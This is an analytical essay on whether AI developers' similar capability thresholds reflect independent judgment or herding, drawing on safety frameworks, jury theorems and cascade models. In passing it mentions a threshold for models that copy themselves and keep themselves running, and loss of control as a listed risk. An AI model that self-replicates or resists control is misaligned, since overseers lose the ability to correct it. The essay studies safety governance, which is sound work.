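# Independent judgment or imitation: how to tell why AI developers' capability thresholds are alike

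## Capability thresholds and how alike they are

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. AI developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, about a dozen companies now have one, and many of their thresholds are similar. Several companies may have examined the same dangers separately and reached the same view, which would be some reason to trust it. Or one company may have written a sentence in 2023 that the others adapted, in which case an outsider can learn little from the agreement beyond what that company thought.

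### What a threshold looks like

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. For models that cross the threshold, the company commits to classifiers (separate programs that screen out dangerous exchanges), exemptions from those classifiers for trusted users only, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and extra security controls. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, covers models that could let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require hiring one of a few hundred world-leading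 specialists.

Neither threshold includes a number, so someone at the company has to decide whether the help is "significant". That usually means estimating uplift, which is how much a model adds to what someone trying to cause harm could do without it. Companies measure uplift against different baselines, which may be a set of tools or a particular year.

It is often unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, its threshold for biological risk was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could, but switched on the safeguards as a precaution. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for much the same reason, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*: their tests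 could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and that this called for stronger safeguards.

### Who publishes them

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a running tally of companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In December 2025 the tally covered twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nine of their frameworks, all but Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's, contain capability thresholds.

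Many of these documents follow from a voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories that had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

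The number does not seem to have grown since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026) also covers twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of experts grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name). Chinese companies had made a joint safety pledge of their own, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that its language closely tracked the Seoul text, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have still published no thresholds to compare.

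Developers keep revising their frameworks, so any comparison is accurate only for a particular date. Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies updated theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold.

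### Two verdicts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) is the clearest statement that the thresholds are alike. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared the biological thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found "slight variations on the same core capability", which it called "non-expert uplift". A model has this capability if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum described the convergence on non-expert uplift as an emerging consensus.

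Amazon's and OpenAI's thresholds, for example, were clearly written by different people but clearly address the same worry. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if its "expert-level, interactive instruction" gives enough help for "a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reaches OpenAI's if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, letting them create known biological or chemical threats.

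The Forum's verdict should carry somewhat less weight because the Forum was describing its own members. Its table also includes only the thresholds "where there is key consensus", leaving out several of Meta's scenarios, so it was bound to show consensus. The Forum wrote that every threshold qualifies the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the two Meta scenarios it reprinted use none of those words. The Forum is more careful in the details than in its headline, finding full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled attackers and no settled meaning for "significant".

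Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion fourteen months later in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They compared the wording of the thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, hoping to derive a common minimum that outsiders could audit. They concluded that the thresholds "differ substantially" and that the companies had produced them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

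Cyberattacks give them their best evidence. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind one. Anthropic has none, since it deferred the question in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026. The gap had consequences two months later. On a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six runs out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two out of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, and the classification brought safeguards with it. Mythos Preview, the better attacker of the two on this test, set off nothing in Anthropic's policy. (Anthropic did restrict who could use the model, but no cyber threshold obliged it to.)

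The "ad hoc" half of the verdict is less well supported. Anterola and colleagues show that the companies published little reasoning for their thresholds, but this doesn't establish how much assessment they did internally before writing them down.

### Alike at what level of detail

On biology, the Forum and its critics nearly agree, and they differ mostly over how closely to compare the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues grant that all three companies' lower biological thresholds have the same general meaning, but call the convergence "only textual" because the companies share a phrase and no way of measuring it. Anthropic has conceded, in a document accompanying Claude Opus 4.7, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its version of the threshold.

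Developers mostly chose the same type of threshold, one based on capabilities. The Forum distinguishes this type from limits on the computing power used in training, numerical limits on risk, and thresholds that start from a harmful outcome and work backwards. It explains the choice by saying that capabilities are easier to measure than risks and are a better guide to danger than computing power.

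According to METR's listing, all nine frameworks with thresholds cover biological weapons (alone or within CBRN) and cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates AI research. The other categories vary more. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Magic, a small developer of coding models, lists models that copy themselves and keep themselves running. The frameworks still overlap a lot, although some of the overlap may be unsurprising, since security experts asked in 2023 for the worst things an AI model could help with would probably have named biology and hacking early on.

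The likeness starts to fray when one asks who the attacker is and what the model lets them do. These are the six thresholds as they stood in May 2025, from the wordings the Forum reprinted:

| Developer | Attacker | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
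| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | A substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Succeeding at complex chemical and biological laboratory work |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor (High level); a low-skilled actor (Critical level) | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |

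OpenAI's novice has some technical training and so roughly matches Microsoft's medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a science or engineering education. Microsoft reserves its Critical level for a less skilled attacker. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources and doesn't mention skill. Anterola and colleagues read "low to medium resourced actors", the phrase in Google DeepMind's later versions, as implying a similar level of expertise. That seems generous, because a virologist with no money is low-resourced without being a novice, and a wealthy cult may have no biologist.

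The thresholds also differ in what triggers them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the company has to estimate harm before it can say a model has crossed it. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model enables a person to make. Magic's biological threshold, in METR's excerpt, refers to a non-expert synthesising "a viable pandemic agent". A model that could guide an amateur through making a crude chemical weapon might well cross Amazon's threshold without coming near Magic's.

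Capability thresholds may look alike partly because they are vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers' thresholds for leaving the baseline unclear and for often failing to specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Two thresholds that don't specify the attacker's skill cannot differ on it, which is enough to make them look alike. Agreement between two companies would mean more if their thresholds were closer to testable statements, but thresholds agree less as they become more testable.

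### Five ways thresholds could come to be alike

Whatever the level of detail, some explanation is owed for the likeness that remains, and there are at least five candidates.

Developers' thresholds may be alike because each company reached them independently, which is presumably what developers would like outsiders to assume. On this explanation, staff at each company ask who would build a biological weapon if they only knew how, conclude that it would be people with some training but no specialism, and write that down. When each party assesses the risk itself and reaches the same view, the result is epistemic agreement.

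Developers can also agree because they started from the same evidence. Suppose five of them read one study finding that language models help undergraduates with laboratory protocols, and all five set thresholds around undergraduates. Even if each thought hard about the study, an error in it would make all five wrong. The study is a common cause, something outside the developers that makes their thresholds alike without any copying.

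Deference and imitation are the two forms of herding, in which a developer adopts another's threshold in place of its own assessment. In deference, a follower (a company that publishes a threshold similar to an existing one) adopts the first mover's threshold because it believes the first mover knows better. A small developer with no biologists on staff might sensibly do this. In imitation, the follower adopts the threshold for legitimacy, convenience or competitive reasons, regardless of its merits. For example, it may need a framework by a certain date, and a rival's is available and has drawn no criticism. The two can look identical from outside, but the difference matters because deference at least reflects the follower's opinion of the first mover's competence.

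The remaining explanation is an outside requirement or a joint negotiation. Three requirements could be involved. The Seoul commitments require signatories to have thresholds but let them choose which ones. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty as benefits of signing. The Code is more specific than the Seoul text about content, asking for measurable tiers of risk defined by model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks that signatories must manage by default: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's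 SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to write, follow and publish a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The statute also requires them to describe the thresholds they use.

None of these rules prescribes the non-expert attacker. The Code could explain why signatories cover the same categories, and perhaps why they phrase thresholds as capabilities, but nothing in its list of risks would lead companies to write thresholds about undergraduates. All six wordings in the Forum's table were public by May 2025, before the Code was final or SB 53 was law, so the rules could have shaped them only if companies took drafts into account. Industry practice may even have shaped the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state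 bills up to June 2026, found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry was already doing.

Developers can negotiate thresholds together without a law requiring it. The Forum wrote its brief after discussions among member firms, academics and government participants. The brief came too late to have shaped the six wordings it reprints, but earlier conversations among the same people might have. Developers also have a reason to want matching thresholds. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that its safeguards protect society only if other developers provide similar levels of protection. Outsiders can supply a common text too. METR has written a template framework for companies, with a threshold for helping people without technical expertise to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. If two companies both used the template, one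 would seem to have copied the other.

A single threshold can have several of these origins at once. A company could take the category from the EU Code, decide for itself which attacker to worry about, and borrow a rival's wording because it was good.

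## When agreement counts as evidence

How much an outsider can learn from the similarity of developers' thresholds depends on why they are alike. The usual starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

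The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, and a threshold only partly answers such a question. It reflects both what a model could help someone do and how much risk a company will tolerate, and six companies could tolerate the same amount of risk without any of them being correct. The factual part is roughly whether a model that significantly helps people without expertise raises the danger of a biological attack so much that ordinary safeguards no longer suffice.

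### Counting opinions

Suppose six developers all answer yes to a question, and each gets such questions right 70% of the time. An outsider who had no idea of the answer beforehand would start with even odds (1 to 1). Each developer says yes with probability 0.7 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no, so each independent yes multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If all six answered independently, the odds that they are right are (7/3)^6, about 161 to 1, and they would be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the last four copied the first two, only two answers count, so the odds are (7/3)^2, about 5.4 to 1, and the six would be wrong about 15% of the time. The outsider would see six published frameworks with the same answer in both cases.

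The 70% is an illustration, since nobody has a record of how often developers get thresholds right. A higher figure widens the gap between six separate judgments and two. At 90%, the odds would be 531,441 to 1 for six and 81 to 1 for two.

Usually the dependence is partial. If n opinions have an average correlation of r (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), a standard statistical formula treats them as equivalent to about n/(1+(n−1)r) independent opinions. With six opinions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.7. The formula also works for the copying example. If two developers copy the first and two copy the second, 6 of the 15 possible pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, so the average correlation is 0.4 and the effective number is exactly 2. Adding more developers helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a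 thousand developers would count as slightly less than two.

The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers, because it measures the precision of an average. Suppose there's a 50% chance that all six developers are repeating one opinion and a 50% chance that they judged separately. The correlation is again 0.5, but the odds after six yeses are about 2.7 to 1, while treating the six answers as 1.7 independent votes would give 4.3 to 1.

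People's opinions can depend on one another even if the people never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent once voters stop influencing each other. Jurors in separate rooms may have heard the same lying witness, and they also share a language, concepts and methods. Suppose six developers read the same study, which points the right way 80% of the time, and each independently interprets it correctly 90% of the time. If all six agree, the odds that they are right are about 4 to 1, the same as the odds that the study is right, and adding sixty equally careful readers who also agree would not improve them.

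Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated", and they prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The 70% figure is also an average over easy and hard questions. On questions where the shared evidence is misleading, each developer may be wrong most of the time, and adding developers then makes a wrong majority more likely.

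### How a cascade forms

Copying can leave a group badly informed even when everyone in it is reasoning well. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explain how. An informational cascade starts when someone's best choice is to follow the people who chose before them, regardless of their own information.

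Suppose companies decide one after another whether to adopt a particular threshold, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each does private research that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier companies chose but not their research.

Company A has only its own research, so it follows it. Say it adopts the threshold.

Company B can infer that A's research was favourable. If B's own research is also favourable, it adopts. If B's research is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out and B has no reason to prefer either choice. Suppose B adopts as well.

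Company C knows that A's research was favourable and that B's probably was. The probability that both adopt the threshold is 0.595 if it is good and 0.195 if it is bad, so before C considers its own research, the odds that the threshold is good are about 3 to 1. Unfavourable research would multiply those odds by 3/7, leaving them at about 1.3 to 1. C therefore adopts the threshold whatever the result of its research.

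Company D can work all of this out. C would have made the same choice either way, so D learns nothing from it. That leaves D in the same position as C, so it also adopts, as do E and F.

An outsider who sees six adoptions and understands how they came about should put the odds in favor of the threshold at about 3 to 1. Two independent judgments would give 5.4 to 1, but B may have tossed a coin. If B had rejected the threshold, C would have been back where A started. With these numbers, though, the chance that six companies decide without starting a cascade is under 1%.

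None of the six has made a mistake, and C's best bet is to follow A and B. But companies that decide later learn nothing from C's research or D's. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, the companies settle on the right choice about 75% of the time, however many of them there are. Three companies that decided without seeing one another's choices would have a correct majority 78% of the time. When the research is weaker, following a cascade is barely better than deciding alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, calculate that if each party is right 55% of the time, the cascade is wrong 43% of the time, against 45% for someone deciding alone.

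Banerjee gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, with a very slight general presumption in favour of restaurant A. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one whose tip favours A chooses first. The next person's tip cancels the first person's, so she follows the general presumption and picks A, and everyone else does the same. Banerjee calls the harm each follower does to those behind her the herd externality. The group could do better if some people had to choose without seeing what others chose. Bikhchandani and Sharma similarly imagine an investor who cares as much about later investors as about herself. She would often act on her own contrary information to let the others know about it. A developer that published an odd-looking threshold because its own research supported it would help other developers in the same way.

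Unlike the people in these models, developers can publish their reasoning as well as their choices. This should weaken a cascade, although Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a 1999 model by the economists Chari and Kehoe in which cascades persist even when investors can share information. Anterola and colleagues found limited justification in the frameworks, which suggests that followers mostly see only the choices anyway. Developers also have more than two possible thresholds to choose from. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, their choices generally converge on the right one, since each person can shift a little towards their own information. A follower that changes "undergraduate" to "novice" might be making such a shift, or might just prefer the word.

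Stock markets have a protection against cascades that thresholds lack. Early purchases raise a share's price until later investors have reason to use their own information again. Nothing makes a threshold harder to adopt after three companies have adopted it, and it probably gets easier, since the fourth has examples to work from.

Cascades should also be fragile, a prediction economists have since tested in laboratories. Adoptions after a cascade starts add no information, so one modest public finding can reverse a cascade of any length. But when people conform because deviants are punished or because they benefit from doing what others do, conformity becomes more stable as more people join.

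### Reputation and legitimacy

In a cascade, companies copy because they think others may know something. But a company could also copy a threshold it privately thinks is wrong. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own.

Bikhchandani and Sharma use two investment managers to explain how concern for reputation can lead to imitation. Each may be skilled or unskilled, and neither they nor their employers know which. Skilled managers tend to see the same signal about an investment, while unskilled ones see noise. If the second manager to choose contradicts the first and is wrong, she looks unskilled. If both make the same choice and it fails, their employers may blame bad luck, since two skilled people could have received the same misleading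 signal. The second manager therefore copies the first, and any later managers do the same, so all their choices reflect one person's signal. Scharfstein and Stein argued that this requires skilled managers to have correlated signals, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper, showed that herding occurs in the model even without that correlation, except in degenerate cases.

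The head of a safety team could be in the second manager's position, with a board or a regulator as the employer. A threshold that turned out badly would be easier to forgive if every competitor had it too. The analogy is imperfect because investments pay off or fail within a few years, while most thresholds will never be tested by a catastrophe. This difference may strengthen the motive to imitate, because a board that can't compare a threshold with results can still compare it with other companies' thresholds.

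The sociology paper *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) explains more broadly why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, and distinguishes coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on. For AI developers, the obvious examples are the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy apparently successful ones. DiMaggio and Powell hypothesised that unclear goals and uncertain technology make it stronger, and developers face a lot of both when they set thresholds for abilities that no model yet has. Normative pressure works through professions, whose members bring the same training and standards wherever they work. If several developers hired biosecurity specialists from the same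 few institutions, their thresholds could be alike even if nobody had read a rival's framework.

This classification doesn't separate deference from imitation, because an organisation that copies a successful one might believe that the other knows better or might only want to look like it. Coercive and normative pressures are mostly common causes in the sense used here. An organisation can also adopt a formal structure to gain legitimacy while carrying on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* explains that organisations do this when institutional expectations conflict with what their work requires. A developer could therefore publish a conventional threshold and make its real decisions by another standard, in which case its framework would be poor evidence of what it believes.

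### The same information, the same choice

Economists who study herding have had to account for people who behave alike without copying each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish intentional herding, where an investor would have decided differently without seeing what others did, from spurious herding, where people with similar problems and information make similar choices. If interest rates rise suddenly and many investors sell shares, the herding is spurious because each is reacting to the news.

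Spurious herding happens when people independently make the same choice because they have the same information. In markets this seems efficient and therefore harmless, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how much agreement proves. If six people read the same study and independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement still rests on one study. So an outsider has to ask both whether any developer copied another and whether the developers had separate evidence.

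Bikhchandani and Sharma think it "may even be impossible" to distinguish empirically between investors who imitate each other and investors who respond similarly to the same information, because so many factors can affect an investment. New York Fed economists complained in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) that earlier empirical studies had looked for clusters of trades and called them herding, when the cause might have been a common reaction to public announcements. Any attempt to infer influence from a group's behaviour alone faces a related obstacle, which Charles Manski named the reflection problem. Economists can at least study thousands of trades, while only about a dozen AI developers have frameworks, too few for most statistical methods. Unlike trades, though, frameworks have wording and revision histories.

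### What it takes for a consensus to reflect knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider can infer that a consensus is based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The main rival explanations are luck, circumstances that mislead everybody, and agreement for reasons unrelated to truth. A 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences is an example of the last. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed widely about safe doses but presented a united front, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject. Miller proposes three conditions that together rule out the rival explanations, and a consensus can satisfy each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

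One condition is social calibration, meaning that the parties share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller's counterexample is the statement of a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, which all delegations could support because terms such as "reproductive rights" remained open to interpretation. Developers' thresholds meet this condition poorly. The Frontier Model Forum found no settled meaning for "significant", and Anterola and colleagues called the agreement on biology "only textual". When physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, Miller limits their consensus to the mathematics they share. Doing the same for thresholds would leave something like "help for people with little expertise is a serious concern", a real agreement that wouldn't tell a company when to act.

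Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and the group isn't ignoring any evidence against it. Scientists trust a pattern more if they see it through different types of microscope. For biological thresholds, the different kinds of evidence could be laboratory trials with novices, interviews with weapons experts and the history of past attacks. Six companies running similar question-and-answer tests on their models would be much closer to having a single kind of evidence.

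The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller asks readers to imagine that several types of study support a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, but that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. No single funder pays for all six developers in the Forum's comparison, but they all sell AI models or build products on them, and each would find it inconvenient if its current models had already crossed its threshold. This could make their thresholds alike even if each company worked in isolation. Miller's history of stomach ulcers shows how separate biases can add up without anyone coordinating them. For about thirty years doctors wrongly believed that excess acid caused ulcers, because an influential paper had dismissed bacteria, bacteria seemed unlikely to survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term treatment than from a cure.

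Diversity is probably the condition that developers meet least by judging separately, because they still share a commercial interest. If an academic panel or a government without that interest reached the same threshold, its agreement would add more evidence than a seventh developer's.

### Whether deference counts

A defender of the developers could object that smaller companies are reasoning about evidence when they adopt a leading company's threshold because they think it knows more, as patients do when they follow a doctor's advice. On this view, their agreement should count for more.

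Deference can be wise and can produce better thresholds, but the resulting agreement gives an outsider no further evidence that a threshold is right. Suppose the first mover is right 90% of the time and its five followers 70%. Even a follower whose own research is unfavourable should put the odds at about 3.9 to 1 in favour of the first mover's threshold, and adopt it. All six companies then have a threshold that is right 90% of the time, better than any follower would have managed alone. But for an outsider who has read the first mover's framework, the odds are 9 to 1 whether it has five followers or none.

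Under a test from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which Miller discusses, another person's agreement adds weight to a claim only to the extent that they are more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. People who blindly follow a guru fail the test because they would agree with anything the guru told them. Someone who accepts a claim after thinking it over critically partly passes. So it matters a great deal whether a follower would ever have refused. If followers adopt 90% of the good thresholds they come across and 60% of the bad ones, each adoption multiplies the odds that a threshold is good by 1.5. Five followers that checked separately would then raise those odds from 9 to 1 to about 68 to 1. If they had judged independently, with their 70% accuracy, the odds would be about 620 to 1.

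Miller doubts that causal independence is all that matters, because groups that discuss their evidence often reach better conclusions than isolated individuals. That is a fair point about meetings at the Frontier Model Forum, where a company with good data might correct one that lacks it. But while discussion improves the shared answer, it also leaves fewer separate answers to count. If six companies worked out a threshold together, outsiders should probably treat it as one opinion, though it may be an unusually good one.

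The argument from deference also assumes that the company being copied knows more. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a very slight advantage is enough to make everyone else follow. If the first mover is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the others all do best to copy it, and the group is right 71% of the time. If the first mover is right only 69% of the time, the next company trusts its own research, which reveals more information, and by a similar calculation the group is right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed party will tend to act first because it has the least to gain from waiting. Publishing first might therefore be weak evidence that a company knew more, but it might equally show that the company was more worried or wanted to influence regulation.

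A developer that defers to another is responding to evidence and may be acting sensibly. But when we count opinions, its agreement should be treated as herding, except to the extent that it checked the other developer's judgment.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio makes Goldman's test precise. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the jury example, 7/3 was the likelihood ratio for the threshold being right rather than wrong. A likelihood ratio can also compare the explanation that developers judged separately with the explanation that they copied.

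Agreement is a sign of copying. If six developers independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, they all agree about 12% of the time. If four of them copy the other two, all six agree 58% of the time, because only two judgments have to match. Unanimity is therefore almost five times as likely under copying. If copying and independent judgment seemed equally likely beforehand, unanimity raises the probability of copying to 83%. The odds that the six are right are then about 6.7 to 1, compared with 5.4 to 1 if they were known to have copied and 161 to 1 if they were known to have judged independently. For the odds to reach 50 to 1, the probability of independent judgment would have to have been 98% beforehand. Real developers choose among more than two answers, so the exact figures don't carry over, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right than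 it seems if there's a serious chance of copying.

A striking similarity can be about as likely without copying as with it, which gives it a likelihood ratio near 1. For example, two frameworks may both cover biological weapons, but companies would nearly always choose that category whether or not they had copied it. An unusual phrase is more useful. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company that copies has a 30% chance of reproducing a rival's distinctive phrase, and a company that drafts separately has a 1% chance of using it. Finding the phrase favours copying by 30 to 1. Not finding it favours separate drafting by only about 1.4 to 1, since most copiers wouldn't have reproduced it either. If both companies might have worked from a common template, the phrase could be just as probable under that explanation, so it wouldn't help distinguish a shared template from direct copying.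 A likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations, so evidence against coincidence isn't automatically evidence for herding.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only when, under each explanation, finding one sign doesn't make the next more or less likely. Suppose 60% of companies that herd paste in a paragraph from a rival's framework, and so do 20% of companies that made their own assessment but liked the rival's wording. Pasting usually leaves several signs at once, such as a shared phrase, the same order of points and the same missing category. Suppose each sign appears 90% of the time when a company has pasted the paragraph, and 2% of the time by chance when it hasn't. Each sign alone favours herding by about 2.8 to 1, and multiplying the three gives 22 to 1. The correct figure is 3 to 1, because the three signs show almost beyond doubt that someone pasted the paragraph, but pasting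 is only three times as common among companies that herd. A fourth or fifth sign of the same pasting wouldn't raise the ratio further.

Signs of imitation are stronger evidence when they come from separate decisions. If a company used a rival's phrasing in its biology threshold one year and rewrote its cyber threshold to match the same rival's two years later, it must have looked to that rival at least twice, so multiplying the two likelihood ratios is more reasonable. But the same person may have drafted both thresholds, so the product is better treated as an upper limit.

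## What developers say about the sources of their thresholds

Developers have said a fair amount about where their frameworks came from, mostly in footnotes, acknowledgements and announcements. A company is unlikely to admit that it copied a threshold, so these statements are more useful for finding out whose work a developer had read than for finding out whether it copied.

### Anthropic's claim of influence

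Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February. It wrote that it had hoped the 2023 original would start a "race to the top", in which competitors published similar policies that might later become industry standards or shape laws. It judged that this had worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "adopted broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. That timing is accurate for OpenAI, whose framework came out three months after Anthropic's, but less so for Google DeepMind, whose framework came out eight months after.

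Anthropic's claim is about frameworks. Anthropic didn't say that either company had adopted a particular threshold from it, and a company could follow its example of publishing thresholds while working out its own. Anthropic is also poorly placed to know what its rivals would have done without its example. When OpenAI (2023) published its first framework in December 2023, it described the work as another way to meet voluntary safety commitments it had made in July, two months before Anthropic had a policy.

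Anthropic had also hoped that thresholds would create agreement about risk. When one of its models reached a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. Anthropic wrote that this "did not play out in practice", although it had some effect. It blamed the ambiguity of its thresholds, since tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one, which weakened its case to others.

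Frameworks spread faster than a shared view of the danger, which slightly suggests that the documents became alike without companies agreeing as much about risk. The evidence is weak because companies can agree on where a threshold should be and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it, which is roughly Anthropic's own explanation.

### What OpenAI has credited

Five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI (2023) announced a forthcoming framework in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit. It said it would not call the document a Responsible Scaling Policy because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. OpenAI was therefore comparing its plans with the existing policies before it had published any thresholds.

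The update also mentioned that OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability threshold and had already reviewed GPT-4. This supports OpenAI's claim to have been thinking along these lines before Anthropic's policy came out. But because the two companies decided together which models to release, they probably didn't form their views of dangerous models independently, even though the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of biological thresholds lists them separately.

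OpenAI also had some biological evidence of its own. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers compared the model with ordinary search engines on a set of weapons-related questions. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a main source of risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and compile it in a form that a non-expert could understand. That is close to the worry behind non-expert uplift, and the tests took place months before Anthropic's policy existed.

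The December framework has traces of this finding. It gave a "rationale for threshold" at each of four levels of risk. In the CBRN category, OpenAI rated a model Medium if it helped existing experts, partly because it might let people learn critical information faster. A model was High if it let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a threat, and Critical if it let anyone at all create a known one. OpenAI considered the risk from helping experts limited, because they already have the expertise and a reputation, but called helping people with basic training "a major increase in accessibility". These steps show why the line isn't one level higher or lower, which most thresholds don't. But the reasons are only a sentence or two each, and OpenAI could have written them after choosing the lines. It also called the thresholds "speculative".

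In the same document OpenAI recognised "other organizations" for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, without naming any. It was more specific in the footnotes to the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In one, it acknowledges that two new kinds of internal report, on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards, parallel Anthropic's updated policy. In another, it acknowledges that its criteria for choosing which risks to track were "informed in part" by Meta's framework.

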